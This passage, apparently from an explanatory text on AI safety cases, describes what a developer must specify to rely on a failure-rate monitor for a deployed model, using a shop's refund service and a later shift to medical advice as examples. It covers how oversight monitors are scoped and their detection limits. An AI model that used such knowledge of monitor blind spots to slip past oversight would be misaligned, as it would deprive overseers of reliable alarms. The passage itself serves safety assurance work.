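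To use such a monitor in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a developer would have to specify the task, the model version, the users, the labelling rule and the limit on the loss. They would also have to state the smallest rise the monitor can detect and how many people that rise could harm before the alarm. For the refund service, the shop can supply all of this from a few weeks of labelled conversations. If the shop later lets the same model give medical advice, it must start again with a new sample, because those conversations can't be used to estimate the new failure rate.
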